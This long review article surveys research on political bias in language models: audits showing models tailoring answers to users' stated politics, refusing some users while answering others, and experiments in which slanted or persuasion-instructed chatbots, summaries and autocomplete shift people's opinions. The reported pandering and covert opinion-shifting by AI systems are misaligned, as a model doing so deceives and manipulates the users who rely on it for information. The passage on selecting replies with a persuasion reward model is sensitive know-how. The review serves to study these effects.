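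A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry without any assumption about the auditor. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can gain at most 25 points but can lose 75. The progressive sentence closed very roughly half of the remaining distance to 100%, and the conservative one removed between about 40% and 80% of the distance to zero. Relative to the room available, the two effects are not so different. Törnberg and Schimmel accept the ceiling and argue that it supports accommodation, since the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right. But that correlation rests on six models, and it would also appear if the conservative sentence moved every model to a similar position.

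Törnberg and Schimmel's guessing test is better evidence, although a model's guess about what the asker wants may not reflect what produced its answer. The models might also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers think this explains part of the shift but not all of it.

A follow-up by the same researchers limits how much of the left-wing lean can be explained by models assuming that the asker is an academic. The researchers tried three more ordinary askers: an average American, a student doing civics homework, and a retiree filling in a survey. On the 30 partisan questions, these moved the answers by at most 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have got noticeably different answers. The lean found in earlier audits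 therefore seems to describe fairly what people get when they reveal nothing about their politics, though it is a poor guide to what a self-declared conservative gets.

A model that shifts its answers more for conservative users may still be less receptive to their arguments. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 simulated debates with four open-weight models. They had left-wing and right-wing users defend the same position for different reasons, such as opposing a tax increase because it burdens workers or because the state is overreaching. The models were still more receptive to the left-wing users, so agreement with the user can't fully explain the difference. Further training on different political text could largely erase or reverse this preference.

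### Answering some users and refusing others

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a format closer to ordinary chatbot use than a single sentence before a multiple-choice question. In each conversation, the user gradually revealed a view, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Presenting both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the systems differed greatly.

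| System | Answers refused | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40, depending on the user |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly answered only strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | Never took one |

On abortion, GPT gave its most conservative users a compromise and its liberal users clear support for abortion rights. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives, though it didn't consistently side with them, and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. A user who gets a refusal can't see that someone else got an answer.

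The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than GPT's because they are based only on the minority of answers in which those models took a side. DeepSeek and Mistral declined to answer the direct question about three quarters of the time, but these refusals could have come too late to matter, because both models had already given replies that leaned toward the user's views while the user was still explaining them.

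How much the answers shifted towards the user's view depended as much on the topic as on the system. All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included as a question with nothing at stake. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four barely moved from the scientific consensus. Gemma held to it but took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. On a scale where 10 matches the consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.64 with an anonymous user to 6.78 with a strong sceptic. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on abortion is a policy, since they readily agree with people about pizza. It is impossible to tell from the answers whether each company chose that policy deliberately.

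Such policies can change without notice. In February 2026, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users an average of 9.2 on abortion when it took a position, and gave conservatives answers near the other end of the scale. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this difference, because an average of about 4 leaves plenty of room to move towards liberals. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit that reported only those averages would have missed the change.

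The users in Timoneda's study stated their opinions on the topic. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok released in March, used language models to simulate users who had different politics but never declared an ideology. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with extreme personas.

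This need not conflict with the firm answers that most of the systems Timoneda tested gave on climate change, because the two studies measured different things. A chatbot can keep the same conclusion about vaccines while sounding less certain or spending more of its answer sympathising with a parent's doubts.

### What real ChatGPT accounts show

These users were all invented, but the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton used real accounts. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The researchers asked participants about their politics separately and did not share the answers with ChatGPT, so the only information it had about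 them came from their earlier use.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question is the same, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without would not show that memory had an effect. The researchers therefore asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of all four answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which had used memory.

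Suppose the two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and the two without it both score 0. The four possible pairs across the two settings differ by 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. The pairs within each setting differ by 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, which measures random variation. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 leaves 1 point as the effect of memory. Chance can make this figure too high or even negative for any single question, but it would average zero over many questions if memory had no effect.

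The actual average was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows that memory changes the slant of answers, which can include making them more balanced, although the project describes the result as more partisan slant in personalised answers. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved it towards both the user's party and the centre.

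A separate calculation showed that memory moved answers very slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 SD. If the shift was the same size for both parties, the answers given to Democrats and Republicans ended up about 0.2 SD further apart, or less than 0.2 points on the judges' scale.

Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers contained an outright endorsement, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, and the project found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Hagar's experiment did find that memory changed the sources, but the memory notes it used directly stated the user's party or view of the media. An ordinary account may contain nothing so explicit.

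These results are preliminary, and the figures may change, according to the project. The participants agreed to let researchers run questions through their accounts, so they may not be typical users. The comparison may also miss some of the personalisation, because switching memory off doesn't hide everything about the user.

### Why do invented users get bigger shifts?

The most obvious reason is that invented users make their politics much clearer than real users do. Törnberg and Schimmel's invented user stated an ideology in the same message as the question, and Timoneda's users spent several turns explaining their views. A real account may contain months of recipes, spreadsheets and work emails, with perhaps one remark about a candidate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that even a clear description of the user has less effect when a lot of unrelated text follows it.

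The questions differ too. "I want your view" invites the model to take a side, and a multiple-choice format forces it to. A question about where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corruption has a largely factual answer, so the model has less room to adapt it to the user. ChatGPT also comes with standing instructions from OpenAI, while Törnberg and Schimmel used the models without any.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by up to 62 percentage points, which looks far larger than 0.10 SD partly because a question counts as changed even if the model only just crosses the midpoint between the parties. On the distance scale from 0 to 1, the same models moved an average of 0.08 closer to Republicans. That shift still changed which party most answers were closer to, so units can't explain the whole difference.

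The Princeton result also covers only part of what personalisation can do. It isolates the effect of memory, because the researchers wrote the questions and kept each participant's wording the same in all four versions. Real users choose their own words, and some announce their politics, as Adam Johnson did in West Virginia. The scripted studies may be the better guide for users like him, while the Princeton figure is probably the better guide for someone who asks a plain question and has rarely discussed politics with ChatGPT. No study here measures how many people belong to each group. The Princeton researchers could test the difference by having participants add a sentence about their politics to half of their questions.

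## Can a slanted model change opinions when nobody is trying to persuade?

Slanted answers can move opinions even when people only want information or help writing a sentence. The shifts are usually small, and researchers have mostly measured them within minutes of the exchange. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly instructed a model to favour one side. These experiments show what a company could do by deliberately slanting its model, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of the milder lean that models already have.

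### Conversation

For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Of these, 695 discussed the two candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. Before and after five exchanges with the model, participants divided 100% between the candidates to show how far they leaned towards each. All three models favoured Biden whichever candidate the user supported, so their slant was mostly uniform across users.

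If each person's lean is counted as a vote, Biden's lead among the 695 rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Only 36 people changed category. Biden went from 317 supporters to 333, and Trump from 312 to 301. Most of Biden's gain came from the 66 people who had been exactly neutral, of whom 16 moved to Biden and two to Trump. The average lean towards Biden rose much less than his lead, from 50.8% to 52.4%.

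The increase in Biden's lead is a before-and-after figure that excludes the other 240 participants. They served as a control group, writing short answers about the candidates and their policies without talking to a model. This matters because putting political views into words might change them. People who talked to a model leaned towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points more than the control group, depending on the model. This is the better estimate of the effect, and it suggests that writing about politics doesn't explain the shift.

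The comparison has two limits. Potter and colleagues recruited most of the control group on days when nobody was talking to a model, so assignment wasn't random and different kinds of people may have signed up for each task. The control group also didn't use a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether the model's slant or something else about the conversation caused the shift. Participants who talked to a model became warmer towards both candidates, by 0.28 points for Biden and 0.12 for Trump on a ten-point scale. A second control group that talked to a neutral model would have helped separate the effect of the slant from other effects of the conversation.

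The conversations were also more opinionated than most. Potter and colleagues didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, but told them to include their "own subjective thoughts" on both candidates' policies in every reply and to keep this instruction secret. By contrast, ChatGPT compared the candidates for Adam Johnson and declined to choose. The experiment therefore measured the effect of models that had to voice an existing lean, which is probably larger than the effect of an ordinary chat.

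The more slanted models didn't always move voters more. Llama 3 was the most favourable to Biden, and it moved neutral voters the most, from 50% to 57%, but Trump supporters the least, from 6.8% to 7.6%. Claude moved Trump supporters from 9.1% to 12.6%. Fifteen of the 312 Trump supporters ended up keener on Trump, and some complained that the model sounded like a Democrat. An obvious slant may put off voters who disagree with it, but the differences between models are based on small groups.

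A later experiment came closer to ordinary use. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Kaufman and colleagues first tested which way each model might push people. They asked 31 models to vote on 495 bills from Congress and 59 Supreme Court cases, and to answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. On the main division between the parties, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans in Congress, but most were close to strong Democrats among ordinary voters.

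Averages like these don't reliably predict a model's influence on any one issue. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on abortion, healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. If it influences its users, it might push the same person left on one issue and right on another. A researcher looking for an average shift to the left across issues could find no effect even if the model had changed many opinions.

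Aldahoul and colleagues matched each topic with a model that gave extreme answers on it. In January and February 2025, they asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly chose whether the participant had to talk with a chatbot for at least three minutes before answering. They never showed participants how the model had answered the policy question. About two thirds of participants' messages were requests for information, and only 3.5% were requests for the model's own position.

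People were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model after chatting with it, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 8 points. Each person answered some questions after a chat and others without one, and the estimate compares the two sets of answers, which removes most differences between people. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing.

The main weakness is that people with a chatbot also spent much longer on each question, typically almost four minutes compared with 16 seconds for people without one. Three minutes of thought, or of reading a neutral article, might also have changed their answers. If thinking or learning about a topic tends to move people towards the model's side, that effect would look like influence from the model. Aldahoul and colleagues found more agreement among people who asked more questions, but the participants chose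 how many to ask, so this doesn't establish that the model influenced them.

The researchers compare the 5 points to the effects of campaign advertising, and they cite an estimate that advertisements change vote choice by less than one point. The comparison needs care because the experiment didn't measure votes, and an opinion on one immigration policy is probably easier to change than a vote for president.

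Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, included the neutral model that both these experiments lacked. They randomly gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, on a seven-point scale, before and after using the model to learn about them. One was a topic that liberals usually support, such as an old law protecting wildlife. The other was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage.

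On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support in both parties. The odds of a more conservative change were about four times as high as with the neutral version. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal version reduced support in both parties, and the conservative version increased it among Democrats. Four out of five participants began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine, so most weren't looking for a debate.

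The neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left on the liberal topics, and the liberal version moved them no further. GPT-3.5 may have kept some of its own political lean in the neutral version, or perhaps a plain description of a law protecting wildlife makes most people like the law. If the second explanation is right, experiments that compare a slanted chatbot with no chatbot would have trouble separating the effect of the slant from the effect of the information.

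In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They showed the model their plan, received feedback and could then revise the plan. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large shifts for a short conversation, but the budget was hypothetical, and nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion.

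The biggest limitation of Fisher and colleagues' experiment is how strongly they biased the model. They told it which side to favour and added instructions about the specific topics. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a side on 76% of the statements, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Few companies would release a chatbot this partisan without users noticing, although 46% of the participants who had a biased version didn't recognise the bias.

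### Factual summaries

A person who asks for a summary of an event may not think of the summary as political. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries can change opinions. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. All the summaries were factually accurate.

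For some summaries, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, and these were the default versions. For others, they asked it to write from a liberal or conservative perspective. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
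|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 (0.14 SD) |
| GPT-4o, liberal perspective | 3.67 | 0.21 (0.28 SD) |
| GPT-4o, conservative perspective | 3.36 | −0.11 (−0.13 SD) |

The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of deliberately liberal ones. Yet when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group. This seems odd, given that they influenced readers overall.

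The likely explanation is sample size. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 2 × s × √(2/n), where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of people in each group. Here s is about 0.7, and about 480 people read each type of summary, so the margin is about 0.09. The observed effect of 0.10 is only just larger. If the readers were split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives, each comparison would have about 160 people for each type of summary, and the margin would grow to about 0.16. Even if the summaries moved all three groups by exactly 0.10, none of the results would be likely to reach significance.

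This rough calculation also fits the other results. The liberal summaries moved each of the three ideological groups by 0.18 to 0.21, and all three effects were significant. A non-significant result in the smaller groups therefore doesn't mean there was no effect.

Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect of zero and an effect of some other size. It gave moderate support to zero in all three groups. A small but real effect can produce this result if the alternative allows for much larger effects, because a difference of 0.10 may then fit zero better than the alternative. Alternatively, slightly more liberals may have happened to read the default summaries, which would raise the overall average without changing anyone's mind. The difference would then shrink once the researchers separated readers by ideology. Random assignment usually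 keeps such imbalances small, but the effect is small too, so it would be sensible to wait for a larger experiment before relying on it.

Another weakness is that both events were left-wing protests. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to many other events, including protests against unions, but they didn't test whether those summaries changed opinions. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either. If it leans left, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* suggests it does on social issues, the experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries made readers more liberal than an already liberal source did.

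Summaries can have larger effects when they take a clear side. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, while a control group saw no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and those that stressed harms made them 0.27 less favourable. Because these effects went in opposite directions, having extra text to read can't explain them.

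Support for policies was harder to change. Harm summaries reduced it by 0.23 SD, but benefit summaries had no detectable effect on it. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle, but they did not affect policy support more. The main limitation is that Xu and colleagues wrote the stance into the summaries, and real ones are often more balanced. But many people read such summaries without asking for them, so even if the effect is weaker, they could influence more voters than political conversations with chatbots do.

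A summary can also be less slanted than the article it replaces. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three browsers produced from articles by 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The summaries had less political bias than the articles. The audit didn't measure readers' opinions, but it suggests that someone who usually reads partisan news might get a more moderate account from a summary.

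### Writing help

When people write with a slanted assistant, they produce the slanted text themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For some participants, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad.

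The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards by about 0.2. In that survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The gap between the two effects suggests that some people accepted sentences they didn't really agree with. People who finished quickly wrote the most slanted posts, but the effect on the text was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

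Most participants didn't notice the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable when it supported their views, compared with 30% when it opposed them. If people mainly notice bias when they disagree with it, a model that matches its slant to each user's views may seem fairer than one that favours the same side for everyone.

Jakesch and colleagues had no group with a neutral assistant, so simply having an assistant could have affected each comparison with the people who wrote alone. The two slanted assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, though, which is hard to explain without the slant. A larger weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their views before the task, for fear that participants would then stick to those views. They asked afterwards what participants had believed before the task, but the assistant had affected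 those answers too, by 0.14 SD. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, the second of which addressed this problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions in favour of testing, and the third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote alone. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list.

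About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions also shifted. This group selected itself, so it may differ from the control group in other ways. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people tend to accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted none were probably less favourable to testing to begin with. That would make the shift harder to detect.

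The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The model's suggestions were liberal on some topics and conservative on others. According to Dolan, people who received suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's side, and the control group didn't. Measuring opinions in advance largely removes the worry about faulty memories. The range of topics and slants makes it unlikely that the effect depends on one topic or one side's arguments.

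Warning participants about the bias didn't help. The researchers warned some before they started and others straight after they finished, and neither group shifted noticeably less than people who received no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they had told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* instead compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. This difference matters because it would be much less surprising if people ignored a routine disclaimer. Science News also reports that roughly three quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

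A general warning did help in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where people talked with models that openly argued for a position. One possible reason is that users can recognise a chatbot's argument as someone else's, so a warned user can resist it, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence. The experiments also used different warnings and topics, which may explain the different results instead.

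Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in all these writing experiments, so the results don't show that the autocomplete in an email program changes anyone's politics. Nobody knows whether the shifts in opinion last.

### Who is easiest to influence?

Search experiments suggested that people are easier to persuade when they know little about a topic. The evidence for chatbots and AI summaries is less consistent. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people less familiar with the issue, but this wasn't true of summaries stressing harms. Aldahoul and colleagues expected chatbots to have less influence on people interested in politics, but found no such difference. Comparing effects between groups takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

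Trust in AI may matter more. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 point for people who weren't. Xu and colleagues also found that, for most of the outcomes they measured, summaries had more effect on people who trusted AI.

Recognising the slant may not give much protection. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed their model's bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. However, those who noticed may have got the most biased answers, which could hide a protective effect. People who said they knew more than average about AI were slightly less affected in some comparisons, but there were too few of them to be confident in this result.

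### Framing, selection and self-persuasion

A slanted text can influence readers through framing, even if it contains no false statement or explicit argument. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a study of news summaries written by models, describes framing as shaping how people interpret events through what a text selects, emphasises and omits, and how it is organised. For example, a summary could present the Seattle strike as 65,000 workers standing together or as a city brought to a halt. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they might leave readers with different views of strikes.

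To look for framing in the budget conversations, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and themes in the models' replies. The liberal, conservative and neutral versions used broadly the same techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, but their themes differed. The conservative version talked more about security and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents. This doesn't show that the themes caused people to change their budgets, because the models also recommended different spending.

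Selective use of facts is easier to see when a model answers some questions more fully than others. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's. When asked about positive effects, they wrote an average of 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump. Someone who asked the same questions about both men would therefore get a more favourable account of Biden, even if every sentence was true.

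Selection can also happen within a single reply. In one conversation from the experiment, a user complained about Biden's handling of the economy. Claude replied that job growth had been strong under Biden and that Trump's tax cuts had added to the deficit, though it also gave Trump credit for the economy before the pandemic. A user who knows little about economics can judge whether these points sound reasonable, but can't easily tell what else an economist would have mentioned.

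None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of framing from the effect of which facts are included. Shu and colleagues kept their summaries accurate, but the GPT-4o and Wikipedia texts could still have included different facts. A better test would give everyone in one group the same facts and vary only the order and wording, then keep the framing constant for a second group and vary the facts. The result would help anyone trying to fix the problem, because checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't catch either kind of slant.

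People may also come to believe what they have written, and psychologists have several explanations for this. People who aren't sure what they think may infer their opinion from their own words, just as they might infer that they were hungry from how much they ate. Others may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and change their opinion to match. Writing about one side's arguments may also make them easier to recall when people answer a survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to show which of these was responsible.

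The results suggest that new information isn't the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues found that people's posts were slanted from the first sentence and stayed about equally slanted. The slant should have grown as they wrote if good arguments were gradually winning them over. In Williams-Ceci's experiment, reading the model's arguments as a list had less effect than seeing them while writing. But the list came before the task, and people may have paid less attention to it.

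It is harder to see how people could persuade themselves with suggestions they didn't accept. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then spent their time judging the suggestion and developing its idea instead of coming up with their own. They still felt in full control because they could reject or edit any text.

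Topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A person could therefore reject every suggestion and still write an essay built around the assistant's ideas. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an assistant continues what the writer has begun and may suggest a topic that the writer was about to raise anyway. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that the idea at least starts with him. The experiments didn't test whether this works.

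## How far can an AI move voters when it is told to persuade them?

In several large experiments, researchers instructed a model to persuade people to take a particular side. A company, government or campaign could give a chatbot the same instructions, so the results suggest how much a deliberately slanted model could change the views of people who agree to talk politics with it. The results may not apply to everyday use.

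### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election to place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Participants picked the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that could search the web, and answered the questions again. The researchers chose at random which candidate the model supported.

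Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards Harris. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, and repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The figures below show how many more people, in percentage points, chose a candidate after talking with a model that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the main rival.

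| Election | Effect on votes for one candidate | Effect on votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 | Trump: 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney: 8.4 | Pierre Poilievre: 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski: 9.5 | Karol Nawrocki: 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of two opposing models, so it overstates how far one model can move voters. Compared with voters' answers before the conversation, the pro-Harris model raised Harris's share by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's by 1.4 points.

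Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effects were smaller because people had already heard a lot about Trump. An experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics fits this explanation. Support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views, according to a referee's summary in the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The explanation also fits research on search engines, which found that people are easier to persuade when they know little. But the three countries differ in many other ways, including how polarised their voters are.

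The American model was also told to make supporters of the candidate it was promoting more eager to vote, and the other candidate's supporters less eager. The first group's stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points out of 100, while the other group's didn't detectably change.

In the US experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its real instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

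### What makes a model more persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared possible causes on a much larger scale. Its three British experiments produced 76,977 responses and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

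Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its effect by about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-weight models. It also made one small model, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's help or safeguards.

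Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The researchers gave models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no version added more than 1. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told the model not to tailor its arguments and found that it was not significantly less persuasive.

The models in these experiments argued for a fixed side and adapted only their arguments to the user, so these results don't show that a slant matching the user's own views is harmless.

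Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, and concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

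The extra claims were often wrong. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under the facts-and-evidence instructions and 78% under the others. Perhaps a model that has to produce more than 25 claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

It is less clear whether false claims are more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The US election experiment provides better evidence, since the pro-Trump model was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

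Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter to persuasion by telling the AI not to use them. In Canada, this cut the rise in stated votes for Poilievre from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. But the instructions, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing", also banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion. That ban may itself have made the AI less persuasive.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise a similar objection in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They also reused Hackenburg's facts-and-evidence instructions with newer models and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 percentage points with them and 20.4 without them.

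Without those instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. Conversations with more of this urging changed opinions more, but that may be because the model suggested action to people who were already changing their minds. Information density is probably a large part of why chatbots persuade, but telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

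### Are chatbots more persuasive than advertisements?

Lin and colleagues could compare their results only with the effects of advertisements in other studies. Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second video advertisement, talk with one of four chatbots or watch an unrelated video. The advertisement and the chatbots all argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The advertisement raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

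The comparison on a second issue is less reliable. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, but a technical fault made the matching advertisement appear as a blank page. The researchers instead estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment for differences between the samples.

The second experiment, in November, tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). The two experiments included 19,145 people and seven models, but only the four models in the first were compared with advertising.

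All four models in the second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. The difference may come from the audience rather than the models. Each model argued against what the participant already believed, so everyone who heard liberal arguments opposed the liberal policy, and these participants may have been easier to persuade.

The chatbots' lead over advertising is measured per person, not per minute or per dollar. In the first experiment, the chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times what an actor could read aloud in a minute. Advertisements also reach people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot. A campaign might still change more minds with advertisements, even if they have less effect on each person.

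### Are they more persuasive than skilled people?

A meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, cited by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. The newest models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for the same ten British policies in text conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

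| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
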